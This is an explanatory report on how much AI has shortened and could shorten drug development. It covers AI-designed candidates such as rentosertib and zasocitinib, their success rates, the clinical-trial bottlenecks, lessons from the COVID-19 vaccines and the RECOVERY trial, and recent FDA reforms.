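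Companies abandon some drug candidates because they no longer expect them to sell well, not because the drugs are unsafe or ineffective. This is especially common in cancer, where many firms pursue the same targets. A cancer drug entering Phase I has a 4.7 percent chance of approval, compared with 19.1 percent for a drug against blood disorders.

Each approval also requires many volunteers. At Chancellor's pass rates, one approval takes 15 candidates in Phase I, seven in Phase II and two in Phase III. With the average trial sizes in the first table, those trials would need about 8,600 participants. This estimate is probably too high, because companies may run fewer trials of drugs that fail. But if AI supplied ten times as many candidates of the same quality, companies would need roughly ten times as many participants, and enrolment is already slow.

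Better candidates would help more than extra ones of the same quality. If the Phase II pass rate doubled from 28 to 56 percent and the other rates stayed the same, one approval would take seven or eight candidates instead of 15. Industry-wide success rates did not change in 2025, although *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a 75 percent Phase I pass rate for AI-enabled programmes at smaller companies. Higher pass rates mean more approved drugs for the same effort, but they do not make any one successful drug arrive sooner.

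### What instant discovery would save

If AI could identify a target, design a drug and complete all the preclinical work in an afternoon, the share of the total time saved would depend on when the count begins. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* followed nine companies from their first financing. *Timelines of translational science* starts when research into the science behind a drug begins, often decades before anyone designs the drug.

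| Start of the count | Years before human trials | Years from first human trial to approval | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical tests, Sertkaya and colleagues | 2.6 | 7.2 | 27% |
| The same tests, followed by IQVIA's ten years | 2.6 | 10 | 21% |
| A start-up's first financing | 5.6 | 7.9 | 41% |
| Research on the drug, OpenAI | 3.7 to 6.7 | 8.3 | 31–45% |
| The underlying science, *Timelines of translational science* | 28 | 8 | 78% |

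In the last three rows, the second column is the total minus the time in trials, which is only approximate when the figures are medians. OpenAI gives a total of 12 to 15 years from research to approval.

The largest potential saving is in the last row. If AI could do in a few years the basic science that once took decades, whole classes of treatment might reach human trials a generation earlier. For a drug whose basic science already exists, instant discovery would save between a fifth and a little under half of the time. Even with instant discovery, seven to ten years remain in every row. At IQVIA's median, a drug that entered Phase I in January 2027 would be approved in January 2037.

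Instant discovery would save a somewhat larger share of the time when a first attempt fails. With the stage lengths from Sertkaya and colleagues, a company whose first candidate failed at the end of Phase II, and which then started over with a new one, would need 16.6 years to reach approval. If preclinical work took no time, it would need 11.4 years, a saving of 31 percent, compared with 27 percent when the first candidate succeeds. The company would still have to wait for the first drug's Phase II results before knowing it needed a second.

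A company could avoid that wait by testing many candidates at once. If each had an independent 6.7 percent chance of approval, 15 candidates would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and 45 would give 96 percent. But drugs with the same target often fail together. After pelacarsen's failure, analysts at the bank Barclays thought Novartis's second Lp(a) drug was unlikely to bring any meaningful benefit either, according to Euronext. A company that used AI to design 45 drugs against Lp(a) would have had far less than a 96 percent chance of success, because most of the risk came from their shared target.

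## What AI has changed so far in drug development

AI has shortened the search for new drug molecules, and the molecules it helps design seem to pass their first human trials more often than others. There is much less evidence that they are more likely to help patients. Santoro (2026) notes that the billions invested in AI discovery have yet to produce an approved medicine.

### Rentosertib, from target to Phase III

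The best-documented case is rentosertib, an oral drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a form of lung scarring. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule.

The company's scientists explain the method in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024). A program called PandaOmics ranked genes by their promise as drug targets, using molecular data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers and grant applications. The team limited the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that many existing drugs block, and filtered for novel targets. The top result was TNIK, an enzyme cancer researchers already knew but nobody had studied as a target in IPF.

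A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK's known structure, and chemists made and tested some of them. The first batches bound tightly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly and liver preparations broke them down too quickly. The team improved the molecules and reached a preclinical candidate roughly 18 months after finding the target.

The team tested PandaOmics by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies would take up afterwards. Companies are often wrong about what will help patients, so success on this test would not show that PandaOmics can identify targets that will.

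Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company chose TNIK at the end of 2019 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The same article gives the company's schedule for the rest of the project. The Phase II dates below come from *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account of that trial. The company announced the first Phase III dose on 9 September 2026.

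| Date | Event | Years since choice of target |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico chooses TNIK | 0 |
| About mid-2021 | Preclinical candidate | 1.5 |
| June 2023 | First Phase IIa patients enrol | 3.5 |
| August 2024 | Last Phase IIa patient finishes | 4.7 |
| September 2026 | First Phase III patient | 6.7 |
| November 2028 (expected) | Last Phase III patient enrols | 8.9 |
| December 2029 (expected) | First Phase III results | 10.0 |
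| March 2030 (expected) | Application for approval | 10.2 |
| September 2030 (expected) | Approval | 10.7 |

The 25 months between the end of Phase IIa and the start of Phase III were longer than the search for the molecule. Once a company has a candidate, Zhavoronkov told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Phase III has a conventional design, with 320 patients taking the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals and 26 months to recruit them, or about one patient per hospital every four months.

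How much time AI saved depends on how long the early work would have taken without it. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time to a preclinical candidate at 2.5 to 4 years. By that estimate, the project would have taken 11.7 to 13.2 years without AI, and AI saved between 9 and 19 percent of that time. Santoro gives four to six years for the same work, which would raise the saving to as much as 30 percent. These estimates assume that the trial succeeds and stays on schedule.

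The Phase IIa trial mainly tested safety, with efficacy as a secondary aim. After a Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The main measure of lung function was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20 ml in the 17 on placebo. The two drugs that regulators approved for IPF in 2014 only slow the decline in lung function, so a real improvement would be a considerable advance.

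The trial had so few patients that the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval is 11 to 186 ml for the highest dose and −116 to 76 ml for placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference of 119 ml between the groups, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The trial also compared several doses, and the best result among several small groups is often partly due to luck.

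Safety is another open question. *AI Meets IPF* describes a low rate of serious adverse events in every group, but the counts in AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) are less reassuring. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had a serious adverse event, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. These results justify a larger and longer trial, but they don't establish that rentosertib works.

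### Other candidates in or near late trials

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it using software that simulates how molecules bind to proteins. In June 2026 it outperformed an existing pill, Sotyktu, in a Phase III trial (Chu 2026, *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*). In two other Phase III trials, according to RTTNews, about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin by week 16. Takeda still planned to submit its data to the FDA in late July (AJMC 2026).

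Sotyktu blocks the same enzyme as zasocitinib, TYK2, so researchers already knew that the target mattered in psoriasis. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computation can help produce a better molecule, but little evidence on whether computers can pick targets. Much the same is true of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines designed with AI and that is entering Phase III, according to MedCity News. An approved asthma drug already blocks its target, TSLP.

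Isomorphic Labs is at a much earlier stage. Its founders built the company on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. MedCity News reports that the company has postponed its first human trials to the end of 2026. When it announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results and said its first programmes were still on their way to clinical trials.

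Any effect of AlphaFold on medicine might show up in patents years before it shows up in drug approvals. In KQED's *AI Was Going to Revolutionize Medicine. So Where Are the Drugs?*, the economist Ryan Hill discusses whether AlphaFold led drug companies to file a surge of new patents. Companies usually file long before they know whether a drug works, so a surge would mean only that they had more molecules worth protecting.

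Other AI-derived drugs have already dropped out of development. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, shelved three in May 2025 while cutting costs after a merger, according to Fortune (2025). Santoro adds that Recursion gave up its lead AI-discovered programme when early signs of efficacy did not last. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

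### Do AI-derived drugs succeed more often?

IQVIA's 75 percent Phase I pass rate for AI-enabled programmes covers only small companies in the latest three-year window. Roland compares it with the rate for non-AI programmes at companies of the same type and size, and calls the advantage substantial. In Phase II, the two groups did about equally well. Too few AI-enabled programmes have completed Phase III for a comparison.

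An earlier analysis by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) found a similar pattern in about two dozen molecules. According to Santoro, 80 to 90 percent passed Phase I, compared with about half historically, and around 40 percent passed Phase II. BCG estimated that AI would roughly double a drug's overall chance of approval, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent, if Phase III pass rates stayed at their historical level.

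Analysts disagree about whether a 40 percent success rate in Phase II is better than usual. Santoro treats it as the industry's ordinary rate. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, the data company PitchBook compares it with an industry average of 29 percent, which is close to Chancellor's 28. IQVIA's comparison is more informative than either because it compares small companies with other small companies, and it shows no advantage.

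The Phase II samples are too small to show whether AI improves success rates. PitchBook counted only ten completed trials. If four of ten succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. Distinguishing a true rate of 40 percent from one of 28 percent would take about 115 completed trials, and even then there would be a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. The Phase I result is more conclusive. If 21 of 24 molecules pass, the plausible range is 68 to 97 percent, entirely above the historical norm.

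Selection could still account for some of the Phase I advantage. Most of the programmes in IQVIA's sample used AI to design a molecule against a known target, and drugs against known targets cause fewer unexpected safety problems. Companies also choose which candidates to test and continue, and a well-funded company may keep developing a drug that a poorer one would abandon.

"AI-discovered" is also a loose term. IQVIA counted only programmes whose use of AI it could verify, but these range from using AI to find a target to using it to choose which patients to treat. A single success rate for "AI drugs" averages over all these uses. A cancer treatment from Moderna and Merck, now in a Phase III trial, is at the far end of the range. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, explain that the companies use AI to choose tumour targets for each patient and combine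 the result with an existing medicine. Success in that trial would be impressive, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether AI can find another drug like rentosertib.

A higher Phase I pass rate saves effort. With Chancellor's rates for the later stages, raising the Phase I rate from 47 to 75 percent would cut the number of drugs that must enter Phase I for each approval from 15 to between nine and ten. But about seven would still have to enter Phase II.

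### Where an improvement would save the most

In August 2026, Andreas Bender and his co-authors published *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that focuses mainly on the mismatch between where AI helps and where drugs fail. They call AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". One of them, David Shaywitz, sets out the argument in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). The group modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and the chance of success at different points in drug development, and found that a better chance of success, especially around Phase II, had the greatest effect.

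A simplified version of the calculation makes the reason clear. Suppose that each drug goes through one trial per phase, at the average costs that Santoro gives: $4 million for Phase I, $13 million for Phase II and $20 million for Phase III. With Chancellor's pass rates, improvements of a fifth would have these effects:

| Improvement | Candidates per approval | Trial costs per approval | Saving |
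|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | $191 million | – |
| Phase I trials cost a fifth less | 15 | $179 million | 6% |
| A fifth fewer failures in Phase I | 12 | $180 million | 6% |
| A fifth fewer failures in Phase II | 10 | $140 million | 27% |
| A fifth fewer failures in Phase III | 13 | $164 million | 14% |

Reducing failures saves the most in Phase II because so many drugs fail there. Cutting those failures by a fifth raises the pass rate by half, from 28 to 42 percent, so companies need fewer candidates in both Phase I and Phase II for each approval. Phase III trials often cost far more than $20 million, which narrows the difference, but Phase II still offers the larger savings until Phase III costs more than about $110 million per drug. Cheaper discovery would not reduce these trial costs unless the candidates were also better.

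AI has made more progress on molecules than on Phase II trials because molecular problems better fit the conditions under which AI does well. Shaywitz lists three: plenty of relevant observations, a clearly defined goal, and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Protein structure prediction met them unusually well, since AlphaFold could learn from decades of laboratory measurements. The only fully trustworthy feedback on a drug's effect on a disease comes from patients, and it takes years.

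Laboratory data are a poor substitute for data from patients, because results vary with the cell type, the dose and sometimes the laboratory, so pooling them can mislead. A model may learn to predict very accurately how a compound affects cells in a dish and still wrongly predict how it affects patients.

Robert Nelsen of the investment firm Arch Venture Partners told Primack and Rychlewski that AI will fundamentally disrupt the drug industry once it has enough data on cells and populations, though he also wants faster regulation. Another investor, Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital, expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork but to change little about the slow work of opening hospital sites and enrolling patients.

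### More candidates for the same trials

The venture capitalist Bruce Booth, who describes himself as a believer in AI for biology, expects a glut of AI-designed drug candidates to lower the industry's productivity for the next three to five years before it improves. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) sets out Booth's argument.

Booth cites a 2001 prediction by the bank Lehman Brothers and the consultancy McKinsey that the newly sequenced human genome would flood the industry with poorly understood targets, raising failure rates and costs. Productivity did fall in the years that followed. Booth thinks AI will instead produce a flood of drug candidates for familiar targets. Small teams can now design molecules that once required a large company, but their models work best close to what chemists already know. He counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight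 most popular targets. He expects competition for patients and shortages of capacity for toxicology tests and for manufacturing trial supplies. He also expects many of the drugs that get through to be no better than existing treatments.

A queue for clinical trials could cancel the time that AI saves. If hospitals can start 100 Phase II trials a year and the number of candidates ready for one rises from 100 a year to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a year. After three years, 150 candidates are waiting, and a new one has to wait 18 months, as long as Insilico took to get from a target to a molecule.

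Companies try to test their best drug candidates first. Having more to choose from should improve the ones they test, but only if they can tell which are likely to help patients. If they can't, the extra candidates bring longer waits and few additional approvals. The record so far fits Booth's worry. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* shows that the number of drugs in development has doubled, while annual US approvals have stayed at several dozen, with 50 in 2024.

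Those who expect more from AI reply that it can improve the choice of target. Ren and colleagues point out that a company that picks the wrong target often finds out only years later, in Phase II. If AI helped companies avoid enough of these mistakes to raise the Phase II pass rate from 28 to 42 percent, the same number of trials would produce 50 percent more successes, with no extra patients or hospitals.

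There is little evidence for this reply. PitchBook suggests that the higher Phase I pass rate may reflect better targets, but better molecules are a likelier explanation because Phase I mostly tests whether people tolerate a drug. Better targets should show up in Phase II, where IQVIA's comparison found no difference. But most of the programmes in that comparison went after known targets, so it isn't strong evidence against the reply either. Rentosertib is a more direct test, but it is only one drug, and the results are three years away.

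Pearlman doubts that a wider choice of targets would clear the queue. He thinks ideas were never scarce and that the bottleneck is finding out whether acting on a target helps the patient. Booth and Pearlman disagree with the optimists mainly about how much researchers can learn about that from a computer before a trial. Booth accepts that crowding can be good for patients, even when investors lose money, because the best drug may come from a crowded field. Zasocitinib, for example, was a second drug against a proven target, and it beat the first.

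The industry's history gives some reason for caution. According to William Blair's *How AI Is and Isn't Rewriting the Life of a Drug*, each new medicine has become about twice as expensive to develop every nine years, a trend that goes back to the 1950s. Analysts call this Eroom's law. The name reverses the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the steady fall in the cost of computing. At that rate, a dollar of research buys less than a hundredth as many new drugs as it did 70 years ago.

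The decline continued even as several advances sped up early research. Shaywitz sees no obvious improvement in the industry's overall productivity from genomics and high-throughput technologies, which let laboratories run far more experiments. Jack Scannell, one of Bender's co-authors, offered a possible explanation in an interview with Lubroth. He pointed out that about 90 percent of projects fail in people, although nearly all of them presumably worked in the mice and cells that researchers tried first. If those early tests poorly predict what works in people, running more molecules through them faster does little good.

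AI could break the pattern if it predicted what happens in people better than mice and cells do. In the table, reducing Phase II failures by a fifth cuts trial costs by 27 percent. If the whole cost of a new drug fell by the same percentage, that one-time saving would offset only about four years of the long-run increase. Companies would need another saving of that size every four years to hold costs steady.

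## How far clinical trials can be shortened

Amodei's prediction of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years depends heavily on how long trials take. If a drug takes ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, researchers can complete only one round of attempts in a decade, even if companies test many drugs at once. If it takes one year, they can learn from a failure and try again several times.

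### Amodei's case for faster trials

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that most progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing, and that the same few people often make several of them. He infers that skill matters more than luck, and that many very capable AI systems could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty summarises the cures Amodei imagines, which include treatments for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers.

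Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to distinguish the benefit from chance. A drug with a large effect would need a smaller trial and be easier to review. He also expects AI to produce better cell, animal and computer models, so that fewer drugs fail in people. He argues that about a year per drug would be fast enough for his prediction to hold.

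The statistics support his point about large effects, up to a limit. For an outcome such as lung function or blood pressure, a standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each of two groups:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ d² ≈ 21 ÷ d²

Here d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients to a quarter. Suppose a trial enrols 30 patients a month and follows each of them for a year:

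| Effect (d) | Patients | Enrolment (months) | Follow-up of last patient (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,050 | 35 | 12 | 47 |
| 0.4 | 264 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 66 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

Doubling the drug's effect shortens the trial by more than two years, and doubling it again saves about seven months. Even a perfect drug would save only two more months, because the trial still has to last until the disease has had time to show a difference between treated and untreated patients.

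Better prediction can also save time by sparing a company a failed first attempt, though it doesn't shorten a successful drug's trials. At average stage lengths, an attempt that fails at the end of Phase II takes nearly seven years. In diseases where many drugs have failed, avoiding such attempts could save more time than any change to the trials themselves. So far, though, AI-derived drugs have shown no clear advantage in Phase II. Regulators would also need a long record of predictions confirmed by trials before they let a prediction replace a trial.

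In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei again suggested that trials of AI-designed drugs might take a year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls this view common but flawed, because a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier. The disagreement is partly about which drugs to consider. One year is plausible for a very effective drug against a fast-moving disease, and the COVID-19 vaccines, which Amodei cites, took close to that long.

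### The COVID-19 vaccines

Moderna, an American company, developed its vaccine with the US National Institutes of Health on this schedule:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists in China publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Moderna and the Institutes settle on the vaccine's genetic sequence |
| 16 March | First Phase I volunteer |
| 29 May | First Phase II volunteer |
| 27 July | First Phase III volunteer |
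| 16 November | First Phase III results |
| 18 December | FDA authorises emergency use |
| 31 January 2022 | FDA grants full approval |

Designing the vaccine took two days, and making and testing it took the remaining 11 months before authorisation. Pfizer and BioNTech were slightly faster. Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December 2020 and the FDA on 11 December.

Moderna and Pfizer shortened their Covid-19 vaccine trials by overlapping the phases. Moderna began Phase II while it was still following its Phase I volunteers, and Pfizer combined Phases II and III in a single trial. This did not require dropping any safety tests, but the companies risked spending heavily on a large trial of a vaccine that earlier results might have ruled out.

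Manufacturing started early too. Moderna signed a production agreement with the Swiss manufacturer Lonza in May 2020, when it had only just begun human tests. The US government committed up to $955 million to Moderna's development work, and in August agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer declined US development money but had a $1.95 billion advance order, conditional on authorisation, and prepared its factories at its own risk. BioNTech bought a working biotechnology plant in Marburg, Germany, from Novartis in autumn 2020 and started production there in February 2021. Converting a plant with trained staff took months, while building a new one would probably have taken years.

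Even so, supply was short at first. The US Government Accountability Office found that Moderna and Pfizer had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, about a third of what they were due to deliver to the government by the end of March. Rushed production also wasted doses. At a contractor's plant in Baltimore, workers contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with an ingredient of AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses.

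The trials finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast. In Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people, the placebo group caught symptomatic COVID-19 at a rate of 5.7 percent a year. The final analysis included 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group. With everyone under observation, a trial of that size would collect 196 cases in less than three months, but it would need more than two years if the virus were a tenth as common. The vaccine's large effect also helped, because it could be detected with far fewer cases than the 993 events in pelacarsen's trial.

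Some of these conditions could carry over to other diseases. Any company can overlap phases or build early if it or a government accepts the possible financial loss. Other conditions are harder to reproduce. Moderna enrolled 30,000 volunteers in three months because almost any adult could take part, whereas Insilico expects to need 26 months to find 320 people with a rare lung disease. Designers of the COVID-19 vaccines could also draw on years of work on messenger RNA and on the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS. HIV still has no approved vaccine after decades of public funding and several large trials. Regulators can give a handful of products their full attention in an emergency, but not every drug at once.

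### RECOVERY and large, simple trials

Trials can also be fast when a drug's effect is modest. RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after its organisers drafted the protocol. It eventually ran in more than 170 hospitals. Doctors and nurses enrolled patients as part of ordinary care, filled in short forms, and recorded one main outcome, whether the patient was alive after 28 days. Much of the other data came from national health records.

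On 16 June, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. In the full results, 22.9 percent of the 2,104 patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25.7 percent of the 4,321 who had usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3 and 41.4 percent. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit, and may have done worse. The overall difference of under three percentage points would have been easy to miss in a trial of a few hundred people.

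The same trial had already shown that hydroxychloroquine, which many hospitals were using, did not reduce deaths. Several treatments shared one control group, so the trial needed fewer patients. With 100 people per group, testing four drugs takes 800 people in separate trials but 500 with a shared control group.

The main lesson from RECOVERY for other diseases is to enrol a larger share of patients. About 15 percent of British COVID-19 hospital patients joined the trial in its first months. By contrast, fewer than 5 percent of US cancer patients receive treatment in a trial, although more than 70 percent are willing, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). But RECOVERY was also fast because it tested drugs with known side effects and measured an outcome that came within 28 days. Pelacarsen's trial had to wait for heart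 attacks to occur, and simple forms would not have shortened that wait.

### Ways to save time in an ordinary programme

A surrogate endpoint is a measure, such as tumour shrinkage, used in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. Since 1992, the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases based on surrogates it considers reasonably likely to predict a benefit, which companies must then confirm. Beaver and colleagues (2018) reviewed the programme's first 25 years in cancer and found that, for drugs with a confirmed benefit, confirmation came a median of 3.4 years after accelerated approval. Patients therefore had these drugs roughly that much earlier.

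The best case is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001, about three years after its first human trial. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) notes that the FDA relied on blood counts, and that deaths from the disease later fell enough to show up in national statistics. Pelacarsen shows the danger of relying on a blood measure. If the FDA had accepted lower Lp(a) as proof of benefit, the drug could have reached patients about seven years before its Phase III trial failed. Of 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up, only 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024).

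Adaptive trials change as results come in, according to rules set in advance. Researchers might drop a weak dose, or move straight from Phase II to Phase III. Mergers of this kind save the most time, because the gaps between phases add about 20 months to a typical programme. Cancer researchers already merge phases. *Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials* (Hwang, 2026) reports preliminary findings that about a third of the new cancer drugs the FDA approved from 2018 to 2025 relied on a pivotal Phase I study. However, checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. If researchers look five times and stop at the first result that passes the usual 5 percent test, a useless drug has about a 14 percent chance of passing. Stricter thresholds at each look fix this, but trials that stop early still tend to overstate the benefit.

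Halving enrolment from 16 months to eight in each of three trials would save two years. Software can already search medical records for eligible patients, and companies could loosen entry rules that exclude people without good reason. The Milken Institute argues that poor enrolment is mainly a problem of infrastructure, incentives and access. HHS's plan lists obstacles that fit this view, including contract negotiations, unpaid work for doctors and costs for patients. The plan also cites a finding that 45 percent of changes to trial protocols were at least partly avoidable. Faster enrolment carries little scientific risk, as long as new sites keep good records and patients still understand what they are agreeing to.

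A company testing a new use for an approved drug can often skip most preclinical work and Phase I, which saves up to four years based on the average stage lengths in Sertkaya and colleagues. AI could search records and biological data for candidates, but they would still need trials, since even plausible ones can fail, as hydroxychloroquine did for COVID-19. The new use may also require a different dose, and few companies will pay for a trial of a cheap drug that competitors can also sell.

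**Simulated control groups.** A model trained on past patients can predict how each participant would have fared without the drug, and researchers can use these predictions to shrink or replace the control group. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the real outcomes, a randomised trial can reduce its number of patients by a fraction of about r². A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves a quarter of the patients, or four months of a 16-month enrolment. Replacing the control group could save eight months but is much riskier, because past patients may differ from new ones in ways nobody recorded. Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982) compared trials of the same treatments and found that the new therapy looked better in 79 percent of studies with historical controls, but in only 20 percent of randomised ones.

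Running early trials in Australia or China can save time. In Australia, a trial can begin within 70 days of the final protocol, according to HHS. American trials must wait 30 days for the FDA, and then ethics reviews and contracts can take up to another 13 months in the worst case. In some data, opening a US trial takes more than 160 days, so the typical saving may be closer to three months than to a year. China requires companies to commit to starting within 12 weeks of applying, and HHS says early development there, up to the application for human trials, is 50 to 70 percent faster than elsewhere.

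However, the FDA may accept the data less readily. Hwang cites a review of cancer trials authorised in China from 2016 to 2021, which found that about one in eight gave the control group worse treatment than local guidelines recommended. In his preliminary figures, the FDA took 12 months to review cancer drugs that originated in China and seven months to review others. The extra five months could cancel out the time saved at the start. Yet 37 percent of the Chinese drugs offered substantial benefit, compared with 16 percent of the rest, so poor quality does not fully explain the longer reviews.

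Several of these savings can add up. Using the rough breakdown of IQVIA's ten years, suppose that enrolment takes half as long, gaps fall by three-quarters and the FDA reviews every drug in two months:

| Part of the programme | Now (years) | Faster (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment in three trials | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Gaps between trials | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Set-up, last patients' follow-up and analysis | 3.5 | 3.5 |
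| FDA review | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total | 10.0 | 6.1 |

A drug entering Phase I in January 2027 would then win approval in early 2033 instead of 2037, leaving several years for sales within a ten-year forecast. Shortening the six years to one would also require drugs with large effects, outcomes that can be measured quickly, and merged trial phases.

### What US regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the FDA announced its most visible reform, national priority vouchers, promising to cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called this timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA*). *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them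 at least eight months sooner. Eight months is about 7 percent of the ten years from Phase I to approval. The agency chose which drugs received vouchers, so the result may not hold for ordinary applications.

The programme's future is unclear. McGovern cites a Reuters report that the FDA has shelved it and has awarded no vouchers since the commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026, but HHS says the pilot is continuing. The agency also had more than 1,000 vacancies in November (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), which makes very fast reviews harder to offer widely. At the start of December, HHS named Sara Brenner acting commissioner, the third person to lead the agency in 2026 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

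In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced that the FDA would by default require one pivotal trial, the kind that supports an approval, instead of two. The company must still supply confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works, and the agency can demand a second trial when, for example, the mechanism is unclear or the trial measures a surrogate outcome. The two officials calculate that a useless drug would appear to work in a single trial 250 times in 10,000, and in both of two trials six times in 10,000.

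Regulators have to weigh that increase in risk against the useful drugs they would wrongly reject by requiring a second trial. Suppose that half of 100 drugs work and that each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a real benefit. If regulators required one successful trial, they would approve 45 useful drugs and about one useless one. If they required two, they would approve 40 or 41 useful drugs and almost no useless ones. This assumes well-run trials and leaves out side effects. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports a separate objection that moving to one trial is inconsistent with recent FDA rejections that cited a need for additional evidence.

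The FDA's move to a single-trial default is a modest change, because the law has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the most common number of supporting studies per approval had been one since 2017. AJMC expects the main effect to be on drugs for common diseases, since cancer and rare-disease drugs often needed only one trial already. Companies also often run their two Phase III trials at the same time. Dropping one then saves money and requires fewer patients, but it shortens the programme only if patients were scarce. BioCentury, in *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), doubts that the policy will bring the surge in drug development its proponents predict.

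The policy's legal status is also weaker than the announcement implied. BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026) reports that Kyle Diamantas, then acting commissioner, promised in a private letter to a member of Congress in July to return to conventional ways of issuing guidance. The FDA had published a revised draft guidance on single-trial approvals by the normal route in June, but draft guidance only sets out the agency's thinking and does not bind it. King & Spalding, a law firm, describes the draft as a shift from assessing the "quality and quantity" of studies to judging the overall strength of the evidence.

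Continuous data review is at an earlier stage. In April 2026, the FDA announced two cancer trials, by AstraZeneca and Amgen, that would send it selected results as they arrived instead of after the trial. The agency had received and checked data from AstraZeneca's Phase II trial. This shows that the technology works, but not that it saves time. The FDA hopes eventually to remove most of the pause between phases, and it planned to choose participants for a wider pilot by August.

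The June plan from HHS focuses on the start of human testing. The FDA (2026) estimates that clearer instructions could save companies 6 to 12 months by helping them submit only the manufacturing data that Phase I requires. The agency has also asked for comments on a pilot in which hospitals and research firms would help prepare and review applications for first human trials. Hwang thinks the pilot is worth considering but wants Congress to authorise it and require protection against conflicts of interest. The FDA is also considering a rule that would require a single ethics review for trials at several sites.

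### Long-term safety

A company can find out sooner whether a drug works, but not whether it causes harm years later. Enrolling more people helps detect rare side effects, but detecting slow ones requires following people for longer. A trial that follows 10,000 people for one year contains as many person-years as one that follows 1,000 people for ten, but it can't detect a cancer that takes five years to appear.

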